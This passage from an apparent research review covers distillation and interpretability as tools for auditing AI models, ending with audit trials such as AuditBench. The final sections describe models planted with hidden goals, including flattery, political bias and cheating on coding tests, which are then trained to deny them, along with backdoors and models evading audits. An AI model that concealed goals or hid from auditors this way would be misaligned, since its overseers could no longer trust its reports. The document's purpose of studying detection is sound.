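Distillation moved the convolutional student closer to its teacher on the coarse measure but further away on the fine one. The transformer student's fine-grained share fell by more than half, to its teacher's value, so it became a better replica even though it matched human outlines less well. The match with the teacher is so close, here and on the two measures not shown, that the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Even if the result holds, two networks can have equal average scores and produce different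 heatmaps for every picture.

### Training a chosen mechanism into the student

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried to transfer a mechanism deliberately, whereas the students described so far kept or lost theirs by accident. Their teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and their students had 1 billion and 3 billion. In the main task, entity tracking, the model reads which object is in each of several boxes and must output the contents of one of them. Earlier research had found the attention heads responsible for this task.

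The first step is to decide which student head should imitate which teacher head. Wadhwa and colleagues ablate each head in the circuit and record the model's accuracy without it. They define a head's impact, in either model, as the student's normal accuracy minus the accuracy after ablation, and pair each student head with the teacher head whose impact is closest. The student's normal accuracy cancels out of this comparison, which leaves

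distance = | teacher's accuracy without its head − student's accuracy without its head |

This rule is odd when the two models start with different accuracies. The smaller student normally scores 0.68 and the teacher 0.85. Removing a student head that has no effect leaves the student's accuracy at 0.68, so the best match for that head is a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.17. The rule also doesn't account for what the heads do, and two heads can affect accuracy equally while doing different things.

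The second step is training, which minimizes the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers plus half the sum of 1 − CKA over all the pairs. CKA compares the outputs of the two heads in each pair at the last token. Training changes only the circuit's heads, which are about 11% of all heads in the larger student. The table gives accuracy on entity tracking.

| Training | 1B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|
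| None | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Output matching, whole student | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| The same, plus CKA on random pairs of heads | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus CKA on whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus CKA on matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Pairing heads at random hurt results considerably, so the choice of partner matters even though the rule is crude. Matching heads also beat matching whole layers on a second task, which asks what a character in a story believes, but for the larger student the difference (0.65 to 0.63) could be due to chance.

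Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the student acquired the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller student's heads on new prompts. Training on matched heads raised the average CKA between partners from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone. CKA between the same student heads and teacher heads that weren't their partners stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. This control shows that each student head came to resemble its own partner, rather than the teacher's heads in general.

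The other two checks are more informative, because CKA was part of the loss and doesn't measure how later layers use a head's output. The first check measured how much of their attention three answer-fetching heads put on the correct object. This share rose from 0.37 to 0.56 with the CKA term, compared with 0.44 without it. The second was path patching, which traces a component's effect along a chosen route through the network. Wadhwa and colleagues inserted each head's output from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, then ranked the heads by how far the probability of the right answer fell. The correlation between the students' ranking and their partners' was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone, and 0.55 with matched heads.

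This is the best evidence so far that matching internals can transfer a mechanism, and not only a score. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the rankings, so the student is still far from a copy. Wadhwa and colleagues also didn't report path patching for the students trained on whole layers or random pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in causal similarity depends on choosing the right pairs.

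To use the method, the developer needs access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit in the teacher, and a student that can already do the task a little. Because the circuit must be known beforehand, an auditor who meets these requirements already knows about the mechanism.

### Matching under swapped activations

An older approach needs no known circuit. In 2022, Wu, Geiger and colleagues proposed causal distillation, which trains the student to respond to internal interventions in the same way as its teacher. During training, the developer runs the teacher on one input and saves part of its hidden state, then runs it on a second input with the saved part swapped in. The developer makes the corresponding swap in the student, using the student's own hidden states, and trains it to give the output that the teacher gave after the swap:

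L(swap) = KL( teacher's output after the swap ‖ student's output after the swap )

To see what this adds to output matching, suppose the teacher adds three numbers by first computing the sum of the first two. The matched part of its hidden state holds 3 on 1 + 2 + 3 and 9 on 4 + 5 + 6. Swapping the 9 into the first problem makes the teacher answer 9 + 3 = 12. A student might hold only the first number in the matched place and add the other two later. It also answers 6 and 15, so output matching doesn't detect the difference. After the swap, though, it answers 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 instead of 12, and the loss pushes it to store the sum of the first two numbers there, as the teacher does.

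Each network receives only its own hidden states, so the method needs no projector and still works if the student's hidden states are rotated relative to the teacher's. The loss also tests the later layers, because a hidden state counts as correct only if they use it correctly. In tests with BERT, students trained with this extra loss had lower perplexity than ordinary distilled students and did better at language understanding, question answering and recognising names. These scores don't establish that the students' circuits matched the teacher's.

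In 2023, several of the same researchers adapted the idea to explain models, using students they called causal proxy models. The student learns to reproduce a model's answers and to predict how they would change if one concept in the text, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review, were different. The researchers assign part of the student's hidden state to each concept. Replacing that part with the same part from another review should then give the answer the original model would give if the text were edited to change that concept. The method needs only the original's answers, not its hidden states. The best proxies were about as accurate as the models they explained.

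A causal proxy comes close to what an auditor wants from a replica, because its internals have a stated meaning and training ties that meaning to the original's behaviour. But it covers only concepts that someone chose and labelled beforehand. None of the recent recipes for large language models described earlier uses either method. Circuit distillation is the most similar to these methods, but it trains for similar activations and uses interventions only to choose the pairs and check the result.

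### Dissection at larger scale and without a known circuit

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, on tasks that can be described in one line. Testing each component takes one ablation, but tracing how components feed each other can require testing every pair, so the work grows quickly with model size. GPT-2's 156 heads and MLPs form about 12,000 pairs, while the 1,056 in Llama 3.1 8B form more than 550,000. For this reason, Haskins and Adams measured ablation losses in the Llama pair but did not trace its circuits.

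Better tools could ease that problem. A harder one for auditing is that patching starts from a behaviour the researcher can already produce. To find the indirect-object circuit, researchers need sentences that activate it and corrupted versions that don't. To find the circuit behind a hidden trigger in the same way, an auditor would need an input that contains the trigger, and could then test the teacher on it directly.

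## Replicas built to be readable

A small student has fewer parts to examine than its teacher, but each part may be harder to understand. Some researchers have therefore built replicas designed to be readable rather than efficient. Most of these replicas are larger than what they replace, or take far more compute to train and run.

### Is a smaller network easier to read?

The main argument for small networks is that an auditor can search them exhaustively. The results may also suggest which parts of a larger model to examine. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a learned map that uses each component's importance in a small language model to predict which components matter in a larger one. On a subtraction task, with three pairs of Llama 3 models, the predicted circuits reproduced the larger model's behaviour about as well as circuits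 found by searching it directly.

Superposition can make a single neuron respond to several unrelated things, so ablating that neuron shows that it matters but not what it does.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared the readability of five-layer language models with different numbers of neurons in each MLP. They trained the models on short children's stories. Some models were dense, with no limit on how many neurons could be active at once. Others were sparse, so each MLP kept only its few most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero.

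GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron based on the texts that activated the neuron most. To score the neuron, GPT-4o-mini then used that description to pick out which of 20 new texts activated it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active at a time | 8,192 | 0.866 |

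The smallest network had the least readable neurons. Extra width made neurons slightly more readable, though each score comes from only 100 neurons and the differences between dense models of neighbouring sizes are within the margin of error. Sparsity improved readability much more, but the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text as well as the dense model with 1,024 neurons.

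Korznikov and colleagues then distilled one of the sparse model's MLPs into a dense one with an eighth of the neurons. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's output vector from the same input, which is hidden-state matching for a single layer. It did this well, with a normalised error of 7.8%, but its neurons mixed the roles of many teacher neurons. When a teacher neuron was active, 80% of the student's activity was spread over about 20 neurons, and it took about 150 teacher neurons to account for 80% of what a typical student neuron responded to. One student neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time.

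The student was narrower than its teacher and had no sparsity limit, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. It does show that a student can closely match a readable layer without being readable itself.

### Distilled and pruned image models

Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, found that distillation made image classifiers easier to read. They used a set of pictures in which people had outlined objects, scenes, textures and other concepts. For each unit in a network's last convolutional layer, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. The unit counted as a detector for a concept if the area shared by these regions and the concept's outlined regions was more than 5% of their combined area. The table gives averages over three training runs.

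| Training | Concept detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 275 | 69.9% |
| Contrastive matching of hidden states | 283 | 70.7% |
| Attention transfer | 287 | 70.5% |
| Matching a compressed version of hidden states | 304 | 71.4% |
| Output matching | 312 | 70.8% |
| Output matching, teacher the same size as the student | 316 | 70.6% |

Output matching produced more detectors than any of these three ways of matching internals, and adding it to those methods raised their counts. All the networks in the table have the same 18-layer design, so the results are about distillation, not size. The highest count came from a teacher no larger than its student.

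The details also make the gain less impressive. Output matching added 37 detectors, but 33 of them were for scenes, and the number of units that detected a single concept rose only from 162 to 166. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) likewise reports that distilled networks learn more visual concepts than identical networks trained on the raw data. But Czufarow and Babin found that distillation made fine-grained heatmaps match human outlines less well, so whether distillation helps seems to depend on the measure.

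Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, did change the network's size, deleting 70% or 90% of a vision transformer's weights and then retraining some copies on labels and others by distillation from the original. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's own decisions about that class while every other node stayed at its average value. Each of the network's 74,160 nodes is a single activation or part of an attention head.

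Deleting weights from the trained network made it more compact but did not make its decisions simpler. In the original network, the average circuit contained 15% of the nodes, or about 11,000. Equally faithful circuits in the pruned networks, including the distilled copies, were larger by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. They contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. With another way of switching off nodes, the difference disappeared for the distilled copy that had lost 90% of its weights, but the pruned networks' circuits were not smaller than the original's in any variant of the test.

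### Training with almost no weights

Sparsity can simplify circuits if it is imposed during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and zeroed the others, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

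They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to switch off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at a chosen level. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same loss on its training text.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark closes it.

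Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. An auditor would want to find weaknesses this way, by reading one model and confirming them in another. But the dense models were not the sparse model's teachers, so the shared weakness probably reflects a common solution to the task rather than copying.

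If the total number of weights stays fixed, making the model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability, partly because of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the units that can handle scattered ones.

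The small circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on short stories, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

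Drori also pruned a model on sentences about two people of opposite sex, where the right pronoun refers to the first person. A circuit can get these right by looking only at the second name and choosing the pronoun for the opposite sex. Many of the pruned circuits seem to do this, because they failed almost completely when both people were the same sex. The full model got 81% of those same-sex sentences right, so it must have worked differently. Drori attributes the failure to the pruning method, not to sparse training. For an auditor, the pruned circuit is itself a small replica, and it can agree with the model on the sentences used to extract it but not on others.

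### Bridges between a dense teacher and a sparse student

Studying a sparse model trained from scratch explains only that model. To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse student alongside it and connected the two with "bridges". A bridge sits before each attention block and each MLP, so a pair of four-layer models has eight bridges.

Each bridge has two parts. The encoder f turns the teacher's hidden state into a prediction of the student's. It multiplies the state by a table of learned weights, then keeps only the largest entries, positive or negative. The decoder g is a plain linear map in the other direction. With h_T and h_S for the teacher's and student's hidden states at place i, the matching loss is

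L(match) = Σᵢ [ NMSE( fᵢ(h_T), h_S ) + NMSE( gᵢ(h_S), h_T ) ]

where NMSE is squared error normalised for the scale of the target. The recipes described earlier use only a term like the second, which asks whether the student's state contains enough to rebuild the teacher's. The first term asks the reverse, and so penalises anything in the student's state that can't be predicted from the teacher's.

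Matching alone would leave the problem of the untrained reader, so Gao and colleagues also run the two models in combination. In one kind of mixed pass, the teacher processes the text up to place i, the encoder converts its hidden state, and the student finishes the job. In the other, the student starts and the teacher finishes. Both must end with the teacher's own predictions:

L(teacher → student) = Σᵢ KL( teacher's output ‖ output when the student takes over at i )

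L(student → teacher) = Σᵢ KL( teacher's output ‖ output when the teacher takes over at i )

The first loss trains the student's later layers to use the teacher's information correctly. Student B in the rotation example, which had the teacher's hidden states but a reader that decoded them incorrectly, would have a low matching loss but a high value for this one. The second loss is computed by passing the student's translated states through the teacher's reader, so it penalises small errors in the hidden state that the teacher would amplify. The student also learns from the ordinary task loss.

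Choosing between the models at eight places gives 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. Training covers only those that switch models once, because running all of them would take too much compute.

The bridges let a researcher test an explanation on the teacher. In the student's circuit for closing strings, one channel records the type of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues changed its value from "double" to "single", used the decoder to translate the change, and added the result to the teacher's hidden states. The teacher's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. They also altered a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the teacher's prediction moved in the expected direction but less sharply.

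These tests are better evidence than a high similarity score because they show that the student's channel corresponds to something the teacher uses. But they cover two hand-picked channels and one small teacher, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

### How many weights can be described?

A readable circuit for one task may contain weights that do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe single weights across the whole range of text a model was trained on.

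They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at the rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To check a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule held and measured how much of the lost performance came back (the recovery). They then restored it only where the rule did not hold (the inverse). The score is

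score = min( recovery, 1 − inverse )

Suppose that zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule holds removes 0.0009 of that increase, and restoring it only everywhere else removes 0.0001. Recovery is then 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
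|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights in the MLPs. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop version of the same study, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which is consistent with the first column.

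Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same text. In this comparison, sparsity roughly doubled the pass rate on the looser test and increased it sixfold on the stricter one. The absolute pass rates are less reliable, since using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to 30 percentage points.

Even in the best case, most of the nonzero weights had no verified description. Some may have a simple role that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also can't reliably score weights with very small effects on ordinary text, which would include any that matter only after a rare trigger.

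### Transcoders and replacement models

Researchers can replace only the hard-to-read parts of the original model instead of training a whole sparse model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did this for MLPs in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). A transcoder is a wider layer trained to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input, with only a few of its features active at a time. They trained transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as readable and faithful as sparse autoencoders.

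Korznikov and colleagues could check this against a known answer, because the neurons of their sparse model are already readable. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of its MLPs, giving both the right number of features. The transcoder's error was 1%, compared with 3.8% for the autoencoder. They also compared the direction that each true neuron writes with the nearest direction the replica had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Learning to compute the layer's output from its input therefore recovered the neurons better than learning to rebuild the output. But a cosine similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even a replica with an error of 1% had recovered many of the true features only roughly.

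At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to every MLP in an 18-layer language model. Their "cross-layer" transcoder has features that read the hidden state at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer m is

ŷ_m = Σ W(k→m) · a_k, summed over all layers k up to m

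where W(k→m) is the table of weights by which features from layer k write to layer m. Substituting these reconstructions for the MLPs gives a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention, so it is only partly a replica, and the features do not explain why a token attends to one word and not another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs at once, the replacement model's top prediction matches the original's on only about half of prompts from a large text collection. Errors in early layers change what later layers receive. For detailed study, Anthropic therefore uses a "local" replacement model, built for one prompt at a time. The researchers run the original on the prompt, fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from that run, and add to each layer whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP's true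 output is (5, 2) and the transcoder gives (4, 2), they add (1, 0).

The local model then reproduces the original exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is because the error terms absorb every failure of the transcoder. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the behaviour. An auditor also has to run the original on every prompt to get new error terms. If the transcoder had no feature for a trigger, the trigger's effect would be in the error terms, which nobody has interpreted.

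A transcoder can even produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. For example, the original may detect a city, work out its state, and then find the state capital. A cross-layer feature for the city can write directly to the last step and skip the state. This takes fewer active features, so a training penalty on active features favours it. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (2026) demonstrates such shortcuts in a toy model with known circuits and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

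Later replacement models have reached higher agreement on narrower tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the same top prediction as the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from the memory tasks under study. This is compatible with the figure of about half for general text, because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ. An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1. With 32 MLPs replaced and no error terms, the images kept their composition and style but lost accuracy in textures, sharp edges and small objects.

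*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses sparse transcoders to turn a base model into an imitation of its reasoning-trained version. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. The adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. The training combines hidden-state matching with a bridging loss, which trains the imitation's layers to work when mixed with the reasoning model's. When the researchers removed the bridging loss, the hidden states still matched closely but predictions from mixed models became much worse, which is direct evidence that hidden-state matching alone does not ensure that the two models' layers work together.

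### Compact or readable

A replica that gives every feature its own unit would need about 28 times the original width for the layer in which Sarkar and Deka counted features. A compressed student saves space by making features share units, so separating them to make the student readable takes more space. The number of active units can still be small, which is why a circuit of a dozen neurons can come from a network with 8,192 in every layer.

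An auditor may therefore want both a small student to search for flaws and a sparse replica to explain a behaviour already found. Neither works well for the other purpose, and the sparse replica may take more compute to run than the teacher.

For some questions, an auditor may not need a readable replica. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. The neurons in a small circuit may still be hard to describe, as the low scores of Korznikov's dense models show, but an auditor who traces the circuit in the original model doesn't have to establish that a replica is faithful.

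Gao and colleagues suggest making sparse replicas practical for large models by training a bridged student only on text about a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal. The student would have less to learn, so training would take less compute, but researchers would have to choose in advance which subject to examine.

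## Audit trials with planted behaviours

An auditor needs a replica to reveal flaws, however readable it is. Researchers can test whether it does by planting flaws in a model, and they make the test harder by training the model to deny having them. They can't score an audit of an ordinary model this way, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws.

### AuditBench

In one trial, three of four teams of human auditors found a planted objective, but a team that has learned the answer can't take the test again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent, which can repeat an audit any number of times, and released 56 models for it to examine.

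The models are versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on 40,000 invented documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that hide the behaviour. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of denial training gives 56 models.

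Sheshadri and colleagues report that denial training with KTO reduced the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for models trained on conversations.

The agent audits each model 16 times with each set of tools and ends each audit with up to ten guesses. An audit succeeds if a language model acting as judge finds that any guess is right. The success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 58.0% with the most effective extra tool, which has another language model write many opening passages for the audited model to continue as plain text. Text produced outside the chat format may show behaviour that the model conceals when it responds as an assistant.

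Tools that read or alter hidden states helped less. When a behaviour was planted using documents and the model was trained to deny it by supervised fine-tuning, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained with KTO, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the agent failed to use it. In models that cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming contests, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Auditors would face the same difficulty even with a replica whose hidden states matched the teacher's perfectly.

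### Subliminal learning

A student could be easier to audit than its teacher if it picked up the secret behaviour but not the habit of denying it. It may pick up the behaviour even from text that never shows it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They train a student on those answers and then ask it about animals. If the student now favours cats, it has picked up the trait from the numbers.

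Part of the signal can lie in which numbers the teacher produces most often. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched how often it began an answer with each number. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

The effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model. Tang and colleagues compared students of teachers that favoured a particular animal with control students, which learned from numbers generated by an unmodified model. The table shows the share of students that gave the favoured animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

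| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much weaker without one. This is a problem for compact replicas, because a small student can't start from its teacher's weights unless developers build it from part of the teacher. The effect can disappear between larger models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original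 Qwen model. Transfer between unrelated models can still work if the training text covers a broad range of subjects.

One explanation is that networks with the same starting weights represent information in the same coordinates. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave the teacher three spare outputs and trained only its ten digit outputs. The student had the same starting weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on random noise. Its digit outputs received no training, but it still classified 54% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

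The student's hidden states had come to resemble the teacher's, although the loss compared only outputs. When Chauhan and Shah moved the student's starting weights further from the teacher's, this similarity (measured by CKA) and the student's accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that traits pass more easily between networks with similar hidden states, which would be a reason to train for that similarity directly. But the similarity may have to be very high. When Chauhan and Shah trained the teacher in larger steps, so that it moved far from the shared starting point, the student's accuracy dropped from 57% to 10% while CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89.

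### Students that confess their teachers' secrets

The experiment closest to auditing a replica is in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worry about models capable enough to recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. A student trained on such a model's answers might inherit its bad behaviour but not its skill at hiding it, so the student's behaviour could be evidence against the teacher.

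Their teachers were the 14 AuditBench models planted with documents and trained to deny by supervised fine-tuning, which are the easiest of the four kinds to audit. Each student started as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, with no secret. The teacher answered everyday requests from a public collection called Alpaca, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens at each position:

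L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ − (1 − s) · log(1 − Σₖ qₖ)

Here pₖ and qₖ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the k-th of those tokens, and s is the sum of the teacher's 20 probabilities. If s is 0.98, the student learns to give all other tokens a total of 2%, divided among them in any way.

Prasanna and colleagues then asked every teacher and student 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", four times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the secret and judged whether each answer described it. They repeated the test with three sets of instructions to the model.

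| Instructions | Teacher | Teacher, simulated best of 35 | Student, best of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its name and developer | 4% | 6% | 16% |
| It has a secret goal and should be open about it | 7% | 10% | 40% |
| It must state its goal and never deny having one | 22% | 26% | 65% |

The student's figure is the highest from 35 checkpoints saved during training, so it could be partly due to luck. To check, Prasanna and colleagues simulated 35 evaluations of each teacher and took the highest result from those too. Luck explained only a small part of the gap.

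They chose the best checkpoint because, for some behaviours, confessions rose quickly and then declined during training. The decline largely disappeared when the teacher had never learned to deny its secret, so the students probably learned the secret first and the denial later. A perfect replica would confess no more often than its teacher, so the method works only while the replica is incomplete.

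Distillation alone might also produce confessions, so Prasanna and colleagues distilled a student from Llama 3.1 70B, which has no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, this student "confessed" in at most 1.5% of answers under the strictest instructions, even at its worst checkpoint. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with users, the rate was 16.5%, compared with 97% and 100% for students whose teachers had those behaviours. A model told to name a goal often invents one about keeping users engaged, and the student did this before distillation too.

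Alternatively, the students may have inferred the secret from answers that displayed it. Some teachers showed their behaviour in over 80% of the training answers and others in about 0.01%, and students of teachers that showed it more often confessed more. Prasanna and colleagues therefore removed every answer in which Sonnet 4.5 detected the behaviour. They trained new students on the remaining text without the teacher's probabilities, which might have leaked what the filter removed. These students confessed about as often as students trained on the unfiltered text.

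One of the secrets is that the teacher becomes steadily more excitable over a conversation. This could barely have appeared in the training data, because every example was a single exchange. Its students still described the behaviour in over 80% of answers under the strictest instructions, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

### What a blind auditor learns

A real auditor wouldn't know which behaviour to look for, so Prasanna and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a few answers from each model and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour, if there was one. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 identified at least the topic of the behaviour from three answers.

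| Instructions to the audited model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Only its name and developer | 25% | 39% |
| Be open about the secret goal | 21% | 61% |
| State the goal, never deny it | 38% | 78% |

The advantage shrank when the auditor had more answers to read. With 20 answers under the strictest instructions, it identified the topic for 87% of students and 80% of teachers. With 50 answers, it gave an exact description in 49% of attempts on students and 62% on teachers. For example, one teacher expresses concern for animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Its student readily described the concern for animals but tended to leave out that it withholds information. A student can therefore give the auditor a quick lead, but the auditor then has to follow it up in the teacher.

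False alarms are a more serious problem. Under the strictest instructions, the auditor read 50 answers from the student of the harmless teacher and in only 18% of attempts correctly concluded that there was no secret. Prasanna and colleagues also used their knowledge of the secret to choose which checkpoint the auditor saw. A real auditor would have to examine all 35 checkpoints, and each would add another chance of a false alarm.

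### Smaller students and better-hidden secrets

All those students were as large as their teachers. Prasanna and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data. Under the strictest instructions, these smaller students confessed in 18% of answers, compared with 65% for the 70B students and 22% for the teachers. An auditor would therefore have found slightly more confessions by questioning the teachers than by questioning the small students.

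This result is the most relevant to compact replicas, but the 8B model's small size may not be why it learned so little. It also started from different weights, which Prasanna and colleagues think is the reason. Their explanation fits the results on subliminal learning, and a test in which students that started as Llama 3.1 70B confessed in 63% of answers. That model shares the teachers' pretrained base but had different training afterwards. Researchers could separate the effects of size and base by testing a 70B student from an unrelated family, or a small student made by pruning Llama 3.3.

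Whatever the cause, the lack of any sign of a secret in a student's answers was not evidence that its teacher was harmless. Every teacher of the 8B students had a secret, yet on average more than four in five of the students' answers showed no sign of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly warns that finding no circuits for deception in a replica is not evidence that the original model is harmless.

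The method also did poorly on AuditBench's better-hidden behaviours. Under the strictest instructions, teachers trained with KTO revealed the planted behaviour in 0.3% of answers, and their 70B students did so in 7%. KTO may have given the teachers a stronger tendency to deny the behaviour, which the students picked up sooner. Or it may have damaged the teachers' stored information about their own behaviour, leaving little for the students to learn.

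Prasanna and colleagues lean towards the loss of self-knowledge, partly because of evidence from the teachers' hidden states. They used a natural language autoencoder to translate these states into sentences. The sentences named the secret 32% to 41% of the time for teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning, but only 5% to 6% of the time for teachers trained with KTO. However, some students of the KTO teachers confessed less as training continued, which fits the idea that they were learning to deny.

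The autoencoder may also be a simpler way to audit. How often its output named a teacher's secret predicted how often the student disclosed it, with a correlation of 0.89 under the strictest instructions. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that distilling a student might reveal no more than running the autoencoder on the teacher.

The trial was easier than a real audit in other ways. Each teacher was a lightly modified copy of the model its student started from, which may help secrets to transfer. None of the models reasoned at length before answering. The method is motivated by the danger that models will recognise audits and evade them, but none of these models did so. Prasanna and colleagues don't expect the method to expose behaviour that depends on a trigger, and a backdoor they tried did not transfer.

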